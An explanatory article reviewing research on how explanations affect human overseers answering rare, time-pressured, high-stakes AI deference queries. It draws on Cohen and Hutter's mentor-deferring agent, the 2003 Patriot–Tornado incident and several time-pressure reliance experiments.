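# Testing explanations for rare, urgent decisions that get no feedback

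## Deference queries and the usual laboratory test of an explanation

Some AI systems work on their own most of the time but stop to ask a person to decide or approve their next step when they reach a situation they cannot settle safely. This request is a deference query, and the person who answers it is the overseer. The system often attaches a recommendation to the query. It may also attach an explanation, which is any material meant to help the overseer judge the recommendation, such as the factors that counted most, similar past cases, a confidence figure, or a few sentences of reasoning.

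Researchers in human-computer interaction have run many experiments on whether explanations help people decide well. In most of them, participants make a series of small decisions with no time limit and little at stake. An overseer may receive a deference query after months without one, have a minute to answer it with lives at risk, and never learn whether the answer was right. An explanation that does well in the experiments may not do well under these conditions.

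### Why a system would ask

Nobody can list every bad outcome in a complicated environment and forbid them all, so many designs have the system ask for help when it is unsure. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, worked out one such design mathematically for an idealised agent with unlimited computing power. The agent receives a numerical reward at each step and tries to collect as much as it can over time. It holds a large set of world-models, each a complete hypothesis about how the world responds to its actions, and updates each one's weight by Bayes' rule as observations come in.

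A number β, between 0 and 1, sets how pessimistic the agent is. At every step, the agent adds world-models to a set, starting with the highest weight, until their combined weight passes β. It then scores each plan by the worst result that any model in the set predicts, and picks the plan with the best score. Suppose (the figures are invented) that four models have weights of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, and that β is 0.95. The first two weights add up to only 0.90, so the agent includes the third model and leaves out the fourth. A bold plan has predicted values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 under the three models, and a cautious plan has 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. An agent that averaged over the models would choose the bold plan, but the pessimistic agent chooses the cautious one because its worst value is 0.4 rather than 0.1.

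An agent like this would explore very little on its own, because almost any new action looks bad under some model. Cohen and Hutter therefore give it a mentor, a person or a policy already known to be safe, who can choose the action instead. The agent also keeps weighted hypotheses about how the mentor behaves. To decide whether to defer, it draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, in proportion to their weights, and calculates X, the reward the mentor would collect if both were true. It then compares X with Y, the worst-case score of its own best plan. It defers if X is greater than Y plus a random positive number Z, or if Y is zero, which means that for every plan open to the agent, some model in the set predicts no reward at all from then on. In the example, Y is 0.4. If the draw gives an X of 0.85 and Z is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2 (a distribution Cohen and Hutter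 offer as an example), the agent defers with probability 0.225.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's own policy ends up at least as good as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. Roughly, once there is enough data, the models that still carry weight agree with the truth about the policy the agent is following. The agent's worst-case estimate of that policy's value is then not much below the true value, and the agent no longer expects to gain much by deferring to the mentor, so queries become rare when the design works as intended.

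The proof shows that queries become rare in the limit, but it gives no rate. It assumes that the true world and the mentor's actual policy are both among the agent's hypotheses, and the agent is only practical to compute when its set of models is very simple. Raising β makes the agent more cautious by letting more models into the set. This can only lower Y, and a lower Y makes a query more likely at any given point. The overseer of a real system built this way should probably expect many questions early on and few later, without a guarantee of when the change will come.

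The safety guarantee depends heavily on the mentor. Cohen and Hutter show that the agent probably won't cause an event that has never happened before (within a limit on how hard the event is to compute). The probability is at least 1 − (1 − β)/(c × w), where w is the starting weight of the true world-model and c is the relative weight of a catastrophic twin, a model identical to the truth until the event occurs and with zero reward forever after. If w is 0.5 and c is 0.01, a β of 0.9999 gives a guarantee of 98%, while a β of 0.95 gives no guarantee at all. But the theorem makes an exception for actions that the mentor chooses, so a catastrophe stays improbable only if the mentor can be trusted not to cause it, which the mathematics assumes. The theorem doesn't account for explanations or for the time since the mentor last answered a query, even if that was a year ago.

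### Five conditions

Rarity is the only feature of a deference query that Cohen and Hutter's result delivers. It is easy to run it together with four others:

- Rarity: long gaps separate one query from the next, so the overseer comes to each of them out of practice.
- Deadline: the overseer has a fixed time to answer, after which the system or the world moves on.
- High stakes: a wrong answer does serious harm.
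- Single-shot decision: the overseer decides once, with no series of similar cases in which to practise or correct course.
- No outcome feedback: nobody tells the overseer afterwards whether the decision was right.

Any of these features can occur without the others. A loan officer makes decisions all day but never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid. An air traffic controller has deadlines and lives at stake, but makes similar decisions many times a shift and immediately sees how they turn out. Someone choosing between two operations makes a single-shot decision but may have weeks to think about it. Rare and single-shot decisions are the hardest to tell apart, and they differ in whether the cases resemble each other. An operator who handles the same kind of alarm every January makes a rare decision, but by the fifth year has seen a series of similar cases.

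Not every deference query meets all five conditions. The permission prompts of current AI agents, for instance, are routine. Separating the conditions also helps researchers plan experiments, because some take much longer to reproduce than others. A researcher can add a countdown to a task in an afternoon, but testing decisions made a year apart requires waiting a year.

### A Patriot battery in Kuwait

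Most of the five were present in an incident early in the Iraq war. At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003 (still 22 March in Britain), a US Army battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery was operating Patriot, a surface-to-air missile system whose computer classifies the objects on its radar. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what the RAF's Board of Inquiry found.

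The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar display indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, coming directly at them. They challenged the track by IFF ("identification friend or foe", a coded signal that a friendly aircraft answers automatically) and got no reply. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the aircraft's crew did not know about. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage, and they fired.

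The computer assigned the symbol using broad criteria. They were based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world rather than the known threat from Iraq, and a Tornado starting its descent happened to fit them. The Board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed if the crew had held off. The crew also had limited information about the sky around them, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they reached their battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. According to MIT Technology Review, Patriot shows its computers' conclusions as icons on a screen. The crew had such a conclusion and a failed IFF check, and the Board's account mentions nothing that would have told them how broad the criteria were.

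This deference query was a request for approval. Cohen and Hutter's agent stops when it is unsure, but Patriot had made a definite classification, which was wrong, and the crew had to decide whether to act on it. They clearly faced a deadline and high stakes whether or not they fired, since holding fire against a real missile could have killed them.

Patriot engagements were rare even in wartime. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, put the American deployment at up to 40 Patriot fire units. In 30 days the system engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, John Hawley (2007) of the US Army Research Laboratory counts eleven engagements by American units, two of them against friendly aircraft. With 40 units, that is roughly one engagement for every four units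 in a month of war.

The crew's decision was nearly single-shot because, though fully trained, they had not practised on the kind of case they faced. According to the Ministry of Defence, their training had covered generic threats rather than how to spot false alarms, and had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but Hawley reports that this knowledge was never included in operator training.

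The fifth condition does not hold. The crew must have learned fairly soon what they had hit, and the feedback was thorough, though it came too late to help with the decision itself. PBS (2003) reported the loss when an investigation was already under way, and the RAF's Board later used witness statements from both American and British personnel. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's own inquiry concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

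### How researchers usually test an explanation

*Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveys the experiments that produce most of the evidence on explanations, mainly through conference papers from 2018 to 2021. The number of papers surveyed is given as more than 80 in the methods section and more than 100 in the abstract. The experiments share a common plan.

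1. The researchers recruit participants, often lay people from a crowdsourcing site. Lai and colleagues found that experts seldom take part, even where the task calls for expertise.
2. They pick a task with a known right answer. Participants might predict from a short profile whether a defendant will reoffend within two years, or whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, or they might judge whether a hotel review is fake. The choice often comes down to which datasets are available.
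3. They prepare the AI's advice. Some train a model, more often a simple one than a deep neural network. Others write the advice by hand and present it as a machine's, a method known as "Wizard of Oz", which the survey lists for eleven papers. Either way the researchers can fix how often the advice is wrong.
4. They divide the participants into groups. One group sees the recommendation alone, and another sees it with an explanation, such as the weight the model put on each fact, similar past cases with their outcomes, or the smallest change that would have reversed the prediction.
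5. Each participant works through a series of cases, and the researchers compare the groups on accuracy, on speed, on how often people went along with the AI, and on questionnaires about trust and understanding.

Participants usually see the AI's recommendation from the start (advice first). Seven papers in the survey explored advice second, where participants make their own judgement before they see the AI's.

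This plan does not reproduce the stakes the Patriot crew faced. Most of the tasks in the survey by Lai and colleagues come from justice, medicine, finance and education, which they class as high-stakes domains. That label describes the subject matter, and a crowdworker who misjudges a bail case sends nobody to prison. Lai and colleagues call the focus on such domains worrying if the participants, consequences and context do not match reality, and they caution that findings about reliance at low risk may not carry over to high risk.

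For deadlines the survey has no category at all. Seventeen papers measured how long people took, which is a result and not a limit, and two varied how long the system took to respond. Lai and colleagues do mention time constraints, as one influence on how far people rely on an AI and as something that future work should explore. Rarity and single-shot decisions have no category either. Lai and colleagues do complain that the field studies little besides discrete decision trials, and they ask for field studies and long-term ones. A run of trials in one sitting is close to the opposite of both conditions, whatever its length. (A survey can miss things, of course, and a condition without a category may still turn up in individual papers. These gaps are evidence about what the field has paid attention to, and weaker evidence about what it has done.)

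The complaint that laboratory studies lack all five conditions goes too far, because many very likely run their main trials without outcome feedback. One reason to leave it out is that participants who hear the right answer after each case soon learn how reliable the AI is, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the explanation. Lai and colleagues' survey lists only six papers that explored telling participants whether they or the model had been right. Those papers examined feedback as a feature, so the count doesn't show how many other studies gave it routinely. Still, it would be odd for the survey to list feedback among special interventions if it were standard. In this respect, the usual laboratory study is closer to a deference query than the Patriot crew's situation was.

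Whether withholding the correct answer deprives participants of feedback depends on the task. Lai and colleagues distinguish tasks where the AI imitates something people already do well, such as recognising a horse in a photograph, from tasks where it looks for patterns people cannot readily see, such as those that predict who will repay a loan. In the first kind, participants can see the AI's mistakes for themselves, which amounts to feedback even if the researchers say nothing. Withholding the answer prevents feedback only in the second kind.

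### Overreliance and underreliance

Accuracy alone hides the kind of mistake people make, so some researchers split it. Overreliance is accepting advice that is wrong, measured as the share of wrong-advice cases in which the person goes along with it. Underreliance is rejecting advice that is right, as a share of the right-advice cases. Imagine twenty yes-or-no decisions in which the AI is right fifteen times and wrong five times, and three participants who handle them differently:

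| Participant | Right advice accepted (of 15) | Wrong advice accepted (of 5) | Overreliance | Underreliance | Correct decisions (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 15 | 5 | 100% | 0% | 15 |
| Ben | 10 | 0 | 0% | 33% | 15 |
| Cora | 14 | 3 | 60% | 7% | 16 |

Ann and Ben are equally accurate, but Ann accepts all of the AI's advice, while Ben rejects all of its bad advice and a third of its good advice. If the advice is to launch, most people would rather have Ben decide, at least if a missed launch does less harm than a mistaken one. Cora is slightly more accurate than the AI alone, but she still accepts most of its mistakes.

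In Lai and colleagues' survey, only four papers measured overreliance and only three measured underreliance. Fifteen used the plain rate at which people accept the AI's suggestions. That rate is 100% for Ann, 85% for Cora and 50% for Ben, but on its own it doesn't show whether Ben was careful or stubborn.

Real incidents seldom provide the denominators needed to calculate a rate of overreliance. Hawley reports that two of eleven American Patriot engagements, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. This figure is not a rate of overreliance, because his count covers only the times crews fired. The rate also depends on how often the computer wrongly classed a friendly aircraft as a missile and the crew declined to fire. Single-shot decisions raise a related difficulty, because one overseer who answers one query scores either 0% or 100%, so measuring a rate requires many people to each face the same query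 once.

### Level shift and change of ranking

None of this proves that the ordinary experiment gives the wrong answer, because an omission matters only if it affects the use someone makes of the result. But there is good reason to expect the omission to change the results, and a designer needs to know how. Lai and colleagues point to older human-factors research in which reliance depended on workload, time constraints, perceived risk and self-confidence as well as on trust.

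Take two explanations, one a full page of reasoning and the other a single line that names the main factor. The invented figures below are the percentages of correct decisions that overseers make with each, first with no time limit and then with one minute to answer. In one possible world the results look like this:

| Explanation | No time limit | One minute |
|---|---|---|
| Full page | 80 | 70 |
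| Single line | 74 | 64 |

The deadline has cost ten points whichever explanation the overseer sees. This is a level shift: the condition makes performance better or worse by the same amount for every explanation. In another possible world the untimed column is identical, but the page takes most of the minute to read:

| Explanation | No time limit | One minute |
|---|---|---|
| Full page | 80 | 61 |
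| Single line | 74 | 69 |

Now the single line does better by eight points. The condition changes the ranking of the explanations, so a test without the condition picks the wrong one.

Someone choosing between the two explanations only needs to know which is better. A level shift lowers both scores by the same amount and leaves the difference between them at six points, so an untimed test still identifies the better explanation even though every number in it is too high. In the second world, a designer who relies on the untimed test chooses the full page, and overseers then get 61% of their decisions right when they could have got 69% right. The untimed results are the same in both worlds, so the designer can't tell from them which world applies.

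A level shift is not always harmless, since the difference between 80% and 70% matters a great deal to someone deciding whether a human check makes a system safe enough to run. The ranking can also hold while the advantage shrinks. If the page fell to 68% and the line to 67%, the untimed test would still pick the better explanation, but it would put the advantage at six points when it is really one. A one-point advantage may not justify producing a page of reasoning for every query.

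The same comparison applies to the other four conditions and to showing no explanation. If a deadline reverses the ranking of explanations, reading time is a likely cause. If the decision is made only once, the cause might be practice. A chart that takes people ten cases to learn to read could rank first in an ordinary experiment and last with an overseer who sees it once.

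## Advice before or after a first judgement, against a clock

A deadline is the easiest of the five conditions to add to an experiment. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024) added one and also varied when the AI's advice arrived. The advice was always a recommendation with a short explanation. Some participants saw it first, and others saw it after giving their own answer. Showing the advice second is a form of cognitive forcing, a term for interface features that make people think about a case before they can accept the advice. This takes extra time, so a deadline might well change whether it is worth using.

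### The alien clinic

Participants recruited online played doctors treating sick aliens. Each alien had a list of observed symptoms and its own treatment plan, a set of rules leading from symptoms to medicines. Some rules led instead to an intermediate symptom, which then counted as a symptom in the other rules. The participant had to prescribe one medicine whose rule the alien satisfied. If two medicines qualified, the better one was the one that used more of the observed symptoms.

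One of the aliens is thirsty, vomiting and bloated, and has a migraine and brain fog. Four of the eight rules in its plan matter:

- Brain fog, or any one of three other symptoms, leads to broken bones.
- Brain fog, or any one of three other symptoms, leads to low blood pressure.
- Migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure together call for tranquilizers.
- Broken bones or seizures, together with thirst and with either vomiting or aching joints, call for vitamins.

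The alien has brain fog, so it also has broken bones and low blood pressure. Low blood pressure completes the rule for tranquilizers, which uses four observed symptoms: migraine, thirst, bloating and (through low blood pressure) brain fog. Broken bones complete the rule for vitamins, which uses three: thirst, vomiting and brain fog. The other four rules need symptoms this alien lacks, which rules out stimulants, antibiotics and laxatives. Tranquilizers are the best answer and score 1. Vitamins are correct but suboptimal and score 0.5, and anything else scores 0.

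The AI recommends tranquilizers for this alien and gives low blood pressure as the reason, which a participant can quickly check against the plan. If the AI had instead recommended vitamins for broken bones, that would also have matched the plan. But a participant who stopped there would have lost half a point, because confirming that a recommendation is valid doesn't show whether a better one exists.

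On each question, the AI had a 60% chance of recommending the best medicine and a 20% chance each of recommending a suboptimal one or a wrong one. Someone who always followed it would score about 0.70. Earlier research had found that early mistakes put people off an AI, so Swaroop and colleagues made sure the first two recommendations were good and adjusted the later ones to keep the average at 0.70. About half the puzzles were easy and half were hard, though they looked alike.

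Swaroop and colleagues counted overreliance whenever a participant gave the same answer as the AI and that answer was suboptimal or wrong, so their measure includes more than accepting wrong advice. A participant who carefully checked each recommendation and accepted every one that passed would never prescribe a wrong medicine, but would still score about 50% on overreliance.

Participants under time pressure saw two timers. One counted down the time left in the session. The other counted down from 60 seconds for each alien, turned orange with ten seconds left and red at zero, and then continued into negative numbers. When advice came after a first answer, this second timer reset to 20 seconds once the participant had given that answer. Nothing happened if participants ran over, so the 60 seconds were a strong hint rather than a deadline like the one the Patriot crew faced.

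There were four conditions: no AI, advice first, advice second, and a mixed condition that randomly used one of the other three arrangements for each question. Participants got feedback on the practice questions but none afterwards. They earned $7, and the best performer in each condition got a $3 bonus. The set-up had time pressure and no outcome feedback, but the stakes were low and the cases came in a long series.

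### Alternating blocks

In the first of two experiments, 159 people each worked through four shifts of five minutes. The timers were on in every other shift, and chance decided whether a participant began with them or without them. These are the averages:

| Condition | Accuracy, no timers | Accuracy, timers | Seconds per alien, no timers | Seconds per alien, timers | Overreliance, no timers | Overreliance, timers |
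|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.58 | 0.59 | 63 | 41 | – | – |
| Advice first | 0.74 | 0.72 | 48 | 39 | 51% | 56% |
| Advice second | 0.75 | 0.75 | 65 | 56 | 37% | 42% |
| Mixed | 0.70 | 0.65 | 61 | 44 | 59% | 65% |

Swaroop and colleagues had predicted that people would overrely more on advice that came first when the timers were on. The overreliance rate rose by five points, but a rise that large would occur fairly often by chance if the timers had no effect (p = 0.13). Advice first was faster than advice second with or without the timers. The clearest sign that the timers affected the comparison was that the mixed condition was significantly less accurate than the other two AI conditions only when the timers were on.

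The order of the shifts explained the weak result. People who began without timers worked differently in their first shift than in their later untimed shift. The later one came after a timed shift, and they kept working about as fast as they had with the timers. People who began with timers behaved in their untimed shifts much as they did in their timed ones. Swaroop and colleagues think that participants learned a quick way to do the puzzles and kept to it, even if it made them less accurate.

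This carry-over ruins the comparison between timed and untimed shifts. People who began with timers worked both of their untimed shifts after a timed one, and people who began without timers worked one of their two after a timed one. So only about a quarter of the untimed shifts came from people who had not yet worked against the clock. In the rest, people were still hurrying, so the averages understate the timers' effect.

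Researchers like to test the same person with and without a condition because this cancels out differences between people, so they need fewer participants. But the comparison only works if the condition stops affecting people once it ends. Swaroop and colleagues saw effects carry over within a span of about twenty minutes, and we don't know whether a timed drill would still affect how an overseer answers a query months later.

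### Separate groups

For the second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues recruited new participants and kept 316 after exclusions. Each worked for one twenty-minute block, either with timers throughout or with none. The puzzles and the four conditions were the same as in the first experiment.

| Condition | Accuracy, no timers | Accuracy, timers | Seconds per alien, no timers | Seconds per alien, timers | Overreliance, no timers | Overreliance, timers |
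|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Advice second | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |
| Mixed | 0.73 | 0.73 | 76 | 54 | 50% | 44% |

Without timers, the three AI conditions did not differ significantly in speed, accuracy or overreliance. With timers, participants who got advice first were significantly faster than those in the advice-second and mixed conditions, but they also overrelied on the AI significantly more. Accuracy stayed similar across all three conditions. For advice first, the timers raised overreliance by 18 points, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.008).

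Comparing the two experiments also shows the carry-over. With timers, people took almost the same time in both (39 and 41 seconds with advice first, 56 and 55 seconds with advice second). Without timers, people who never saw a clock took longer per alien than people who alternated, by 28 seconds with advice first and 14 seconds with advice second.

The timers did not reverse the order of the two arrangements on any measure, but they considerably widened the gaps in speed and overreliance. Without timers, advice first was three seconds faster and five points worse on overreliance. Advice second was two points more accurate both with and without timers, though neither lead is statistically distinguishable from zero, and the timers lowered accuracy in both arrangements by a small amount, three points. A designer with only the untimed results would have had no reason to prefer either arrangement.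 With the timed results, the choice depends on whether the designer cares more about speed or about accepted mistakes.

It is also uncertain whether the timers widened the gaps between advice first and advice second. Swaroop and colleagues compared the two arrangements separately within the timed and untimed groups, but a difference can be significant in one set of groups and not in the other without the two differences being significantly different from each other. In a rough check using the published standard errors, the gap in speed grew by 11 seconds and the gap in overreliance by 10 points, each with a standard error of about 9, so chance could have produced increases of that size. There is stronger evidence that overreliance rose within advice first than that the timers harmed advice first more than advice second.

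### What the extra overreliance cost

With advice first, overreliance on bad recommendations rose by 18 points, but accuracy fell by only three. This is mostly because only 40% of the recommendations were bad, so the rise affected about 7% of the aliens, and half of the bad recommendations still earned half a point. If the extra acceptances were spread evenly over suboptimal and wrong medicines, and everyone would otherwise have found the best one, accuracy would fall by about five points. People who hurry also accept some good recommendations that they might otherwise have rejected, which offsets some of that loss.

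So the stable accuracy depends on the AI being right most of the time. A system that stops to ask because it is unsure is probably wrong more often than usual in those cases. If 80% of the recommendations had been bad and people had behaved the same way, the loss would have doubled.

The value of the time saved also depends on the setting. In the clinic, a participant who finishes early moves on to the next alien. At the average rates with timers, a participant would get through about 29 aliens and score 22 points in twenty minutes with advice first, compared with 22 aliens and 17 points with advice second. By that measure, advice first is clearly better. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), which deals with decision support for emergency medicine, draws a similar conclusion from the experiment, that advice first may offer the better trade-off between accuracy and time when people are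 short of time.

An overseer with only one query to answer has no next case on which to use any time saved. If both arrangements let the overseer answer before the deadline, the 14-second difference doesn't matter, and only the quality of the decision counts. With a 45-second deadline, however, the average response time is within the limit when advice comes first but over it when advice comes second. Swaroop and colleagues did not test a hard cutoff. Their timer ran on into negative numbers, so no answer ever arrived too late. A hard cutoff could turn the difference in speed into a difference in accuracy, which would change how the two arrangements rank.

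The mixed condition offers a little evidence about rarity. Earlier work by Noti and Chen found that people rely more on advice when they see it less often, called the scarcity effect. Swaroop and colleagues also found this effect among participants without timers. On questions where advice came first, participants in the mixed condition overrelied more than those who got advice first every time. With timers, they found no such difference. They suggest that time pressure had already increased overreliance and that scarcity added nothing. Scarce advice in this experiment still came every few minutes, much more often than it would for an overseer who hears from the system twice a year.

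### People who overrely, and people who mostly don't

Swaroop and colleagues also ranked participants by overreliance and called the top half overreliers. People tended to stay in the same half, which is the finding, since the split itself always produces two equal groups. In the experiment with separate groups, a participant's overreliance in the first ten minutes was a good predictor of their overreliance in the last ten, with and without timers.

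The half who overrelied less on the AI outscored both the AI alone and people who had no AI. The half who overrelied more did not outscore both. Some of this follows from the definition, because people who accept fewer bad recommendations tend to score better. But the pattern largely held when Swaroop and colleagues sorted people by their overreliance in the first ten minutes and scored them on the last ten, which removes most of the circularity.

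The better order for advice also differs between overreliers and the other half of participants. On hard puzzles in the mixed condition, with timers on, overreliers scored 55% with advice first and 70% with advice second. The other half were about as accurate either way, and faster with advice first. No other result in the study showed a large effect of advice timing on accuracy, and this one came from an exploratory analysis, so it is best treated as tentative until a follow-up study tests it.

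In a follow-up, *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, the same team (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025) first looked for a quick way to tell the two groups apart. They gave 147 people a few "probe questions", for which they deliberately made the AI's recommendation wrong. Two probes were enough to classify people with 92% accuracy, and adding response times and personality scores did not improve the accuracy. In both experiments, overreliers reported less effort than the others.

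In the other experiment, 526 people answered two probes and then got one of several patterns of assistance. The pattern for overreliers gave advice first when the AI was certain and no advice when it was uncertain. With this pattern, overreliers scored three points above the AI's accuracy, while overreliers who got advice first on every question scored three points below it. The other half of participants gained nothing in accuracy from a pattern chosen for them. The benefit for overreliers depends on how the researchers defined uncertainty. They treated the AI as uncertain exactly when its recommendation was wrong, so the pattern withheld every wrong recommendation from overreliers. No real system can detect its own errors that reliably.

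Everyone in the follow-up worked with timers, so it can't test the difference between timed and untimed groups. It did find another carry-over effect, again in an exploratory analysis. Among the people who overrelied less, those who kept getting a random mix of assistance accepted 18% of the wrong recommendations, while those who switched after about six minutes to the pattern chosen for them accepted 41%. Swaroop and colleagues think six minutes was too short for people to learn to check what the AI told them. If so, these experiments partly measure a skill that people pick up during the session, which an overseer answering a first query hasn't had the chance to learn.

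The team suspect that overreliance varies with the task, the form of assistance and perhaps the person's day, rather than being a fixed trait. If so, an interface fitted to each overseer after probing them during training may not suit them later. Overreliance that is stable over twenty minutes is only weak evidence that it would be stable over a year.

### Time before the advice and time after it

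When advice comes after a first judgement, a deadline can shorten the time for making that judgement, the time for weighing the advice, or both. The timers in the alien clinic shortened both. *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) varied the two separately. Participants solved spatial reasoning problems and estimated counts, first answering without the AI, then giving a final answer after seeing its suggestion.

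People were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to make the final decision. The effect of having longer for the first look depended on the task. People tended to stick to their first answers.

This result and the one from the alien clinic, where people with less time relied on the AI more, can both hold if people in a hurry tend to keep whichever answer they already have. When the advice comes first, that answer is the AI's, and people have to work out the problem themselves to reject it. If they make their own judgement first, they have to work out why the AI disagrees before giving it up. Swaroop and colleagues cite older research on anchoring that is consistent with this explanation. It found that people start from the first value they meet and adjust away from it with effort, and that they stop adjusting sooner under time pressure.

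If this is right, a deadline makes people more likely to rely too much on advice they see before making their own judgement, and too little on advice they see afterwards. The designer then has to ask which mistake would do more harm. The Patriot crew saw the computer's classification from the start, so haste would have made them more likely to accept it.

This account fits the main results of Swaroop and of Cao, but it is still a hypothesis. Cao and colleagues' finding covers following the AI when it was right as well as when it was wrong, so the people with more time may have been making better use of good advice. In the alien clinic, overreliance with advice second rose slightly under the timers, from 36% to 44%, when it should have fallen if the account were right. This may be because the timers also rushed the first answer, and a rushed answer is easier to abandon than a considered one.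 In a study of pathologists, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), reliance on the AI also rose under time pressure. To test the account, someone would have to vary the order of the advice together with separate time limits on the two periods, and measure reliance on right and wrong advice separately.

### Fixed limits of a few seconds

Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, conclude that an automated aid can reduce the damage done by time pressure, but only if its advice follows the person's own assessment. This is nearly the opposite of what others have recommended on the basis of the alien clinic. Participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect an X-ray image of luggage, and worked alone, with a highly reliable aid or with an unreliable one. In one experiment, the aid gave its advice before the inspection, and the shorter limit hurt performance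 whether or not people had an aid. In another, the advice came after the inspection, and the shorter limit hurt only the people who worked alone.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each team measured. In the alien clinic, people could finish early, and giving advice first looked good because it helped them do so. Rieger and Manzey fixed the inspection time in their luggage task, so giving advice first could save little time and the comparison depended on the quality of the decisions. A deference query with a fixed deadline is more like the luggage task in this respect. But the time limit there applied to inspecting the image, so the results don't show how people would do if they had to take in the advice within the same few seconds. The two orders of advice were also tested in separate experiments, and each participant worked at both speeds, the kind of design that caused problems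 in the alien clinic.

Some researchers have thought that time pressure might help people use an aid. According to *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, Rice and Keller (2009) found that people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. People under time pressure followed it and did as well as the aid or better. Rieger and Manzey found no such benefit in either of their experiments, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid by itself. Hurrying people into agreement can help only if the aid is usually right, so it is a poor way to handle queries that a system sends because it is unsure.

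Two more studies are closer to military decisions. Tatasciore and Loft (2024) had people assign uncrewed vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting automated advice. People caught fewer of the automation's errors when they had 12 seconds per decision instead of 25. This agrees with the alien clinic study, where time pressure increased overreliance when people saw the advice first.

In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) had 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels play drone operators with either 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack. In half of the conditions, an AI gave a recommendation after the participants had reviewed the scenario. The researchers expected the shorter limit to increase overreliance. The only effect they report on the rate of attacks is that of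 the scenario. Participants attacked in 96% of the cases where an attack was clearly justified, 2% of those where it clearly was not, and 60% of the moral dilemmas.

Salatino and colleagues found that cadets felt slightly less responsible for their decisions under the shorter time limit. The average rating fell from 73 to 71 on a scale from −100 to 100, and having the AI lowered it from 75 to 69. They treat the effect of the shorter limit as support for the idea that time pressure may lead to overreliance. But a cadet can feel less responsible for a decision and still reject a bad recommendation, and the study does not report how often the cadets rejected bad recommendations.

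## Explanations with money at stake and thirty seconds to answer

People in the alien clinic lost nothing by running past the timer. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, paid no bonus for a correct answer that took longer than 30 seconds. In a separate condition without a time limit, they fined people for mistakes. They also compared two kinds of explanation with no explanation, so their experiment offers evidence on whether pressure changes which explanation works best. Swaroop and colleagues couldn't examine this because they always showed the same kind of explanation.

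### Judging hotel reviews

The 302 participants, all from the crowdsourcing site Prolific, read favourable hotel reviews of 45 to 120 words and had to say which were genuine. Some reviews came from travel websites, and paid writers had invented the rest. People are bad at this task. They are right about 55% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Haduong and Smith chose it partly for that reason, so that prior skill would not affect how people used the advice.

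Each participant judged a review alone, saw the AI's advice, and then confirmed or changed the answer. After two practice reviews, nobody told them whether they were right. Everyone judged eight reviews under each of three kinds of pressure, in random order:

- Baseline: $0.50 for every correct answer.
- Fine: the same bonus, with $0.80 taken away for every wrong answer.
- Time limit: $0.50 for a correct answer, but only within 30 seconds, with a countdown on the screen.

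About a third of the participants saw the advice without an explanation. Another third saw words highlighted by LIME, a technique that estimates how much each word contributed to the AI's answer. The rest read a text by ChatGPT. Haduong and Smith gave ChatGPT the review and the AI's label, and asked it to explain in under 50 words why that label was right. ChatGPT could argue for either label, and its text contained no information about how the AI had reached its answer.

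The AI was a simple text classifier that was right about 86% of the time in testing. For the experiment, Haduong and Smith chose reviews so that it was right on exactly half of them, and they didn't tell participants how accurate it was. Always following it would have been no better than guessing at random. Accuracy that low is unrealistic for most products, though less so for deference queries.

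### Two measures of reliance

The experiment used two measures from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023). Both compare a person's answers before and after the advice, so they only work when people answer once before seeing it.

Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

Relative self-reliance = right first answers kept after wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

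Higher is better for both. Suppose that Dana, an invented participant, judges the eight reviews in one condition like this:

| AI's advice | Dana's first answer | Number of reviews | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1 | 0 |

Her relative AI reliance is 1/2, or 50%, and her relative self-reliance is 2/3, or 67%. The other two rows don't count towards either measure because the AI agreed with her in both. Her overreliance is 2/4, or 50%, because it also counts the review she had got wrong by herself.

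The advice corrected one of Dana's answers and spoiled another, so Dana got five reviews right both before and after it. Accuracy alone would not show either change. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* argues that researchers often conflate how people rely on an AI with how good their decisions are.

The two measures are most useful together. Someone who gives way in 40% of disagreements with the AI, whether or not the AI is right, scores on average 40% on relative AI reliance and 60% on relative self-reliance. If they start giving way more often, the first score rises and the second falls by the same amount. If both scores fall, people must have become worse at telling good advice from bad.

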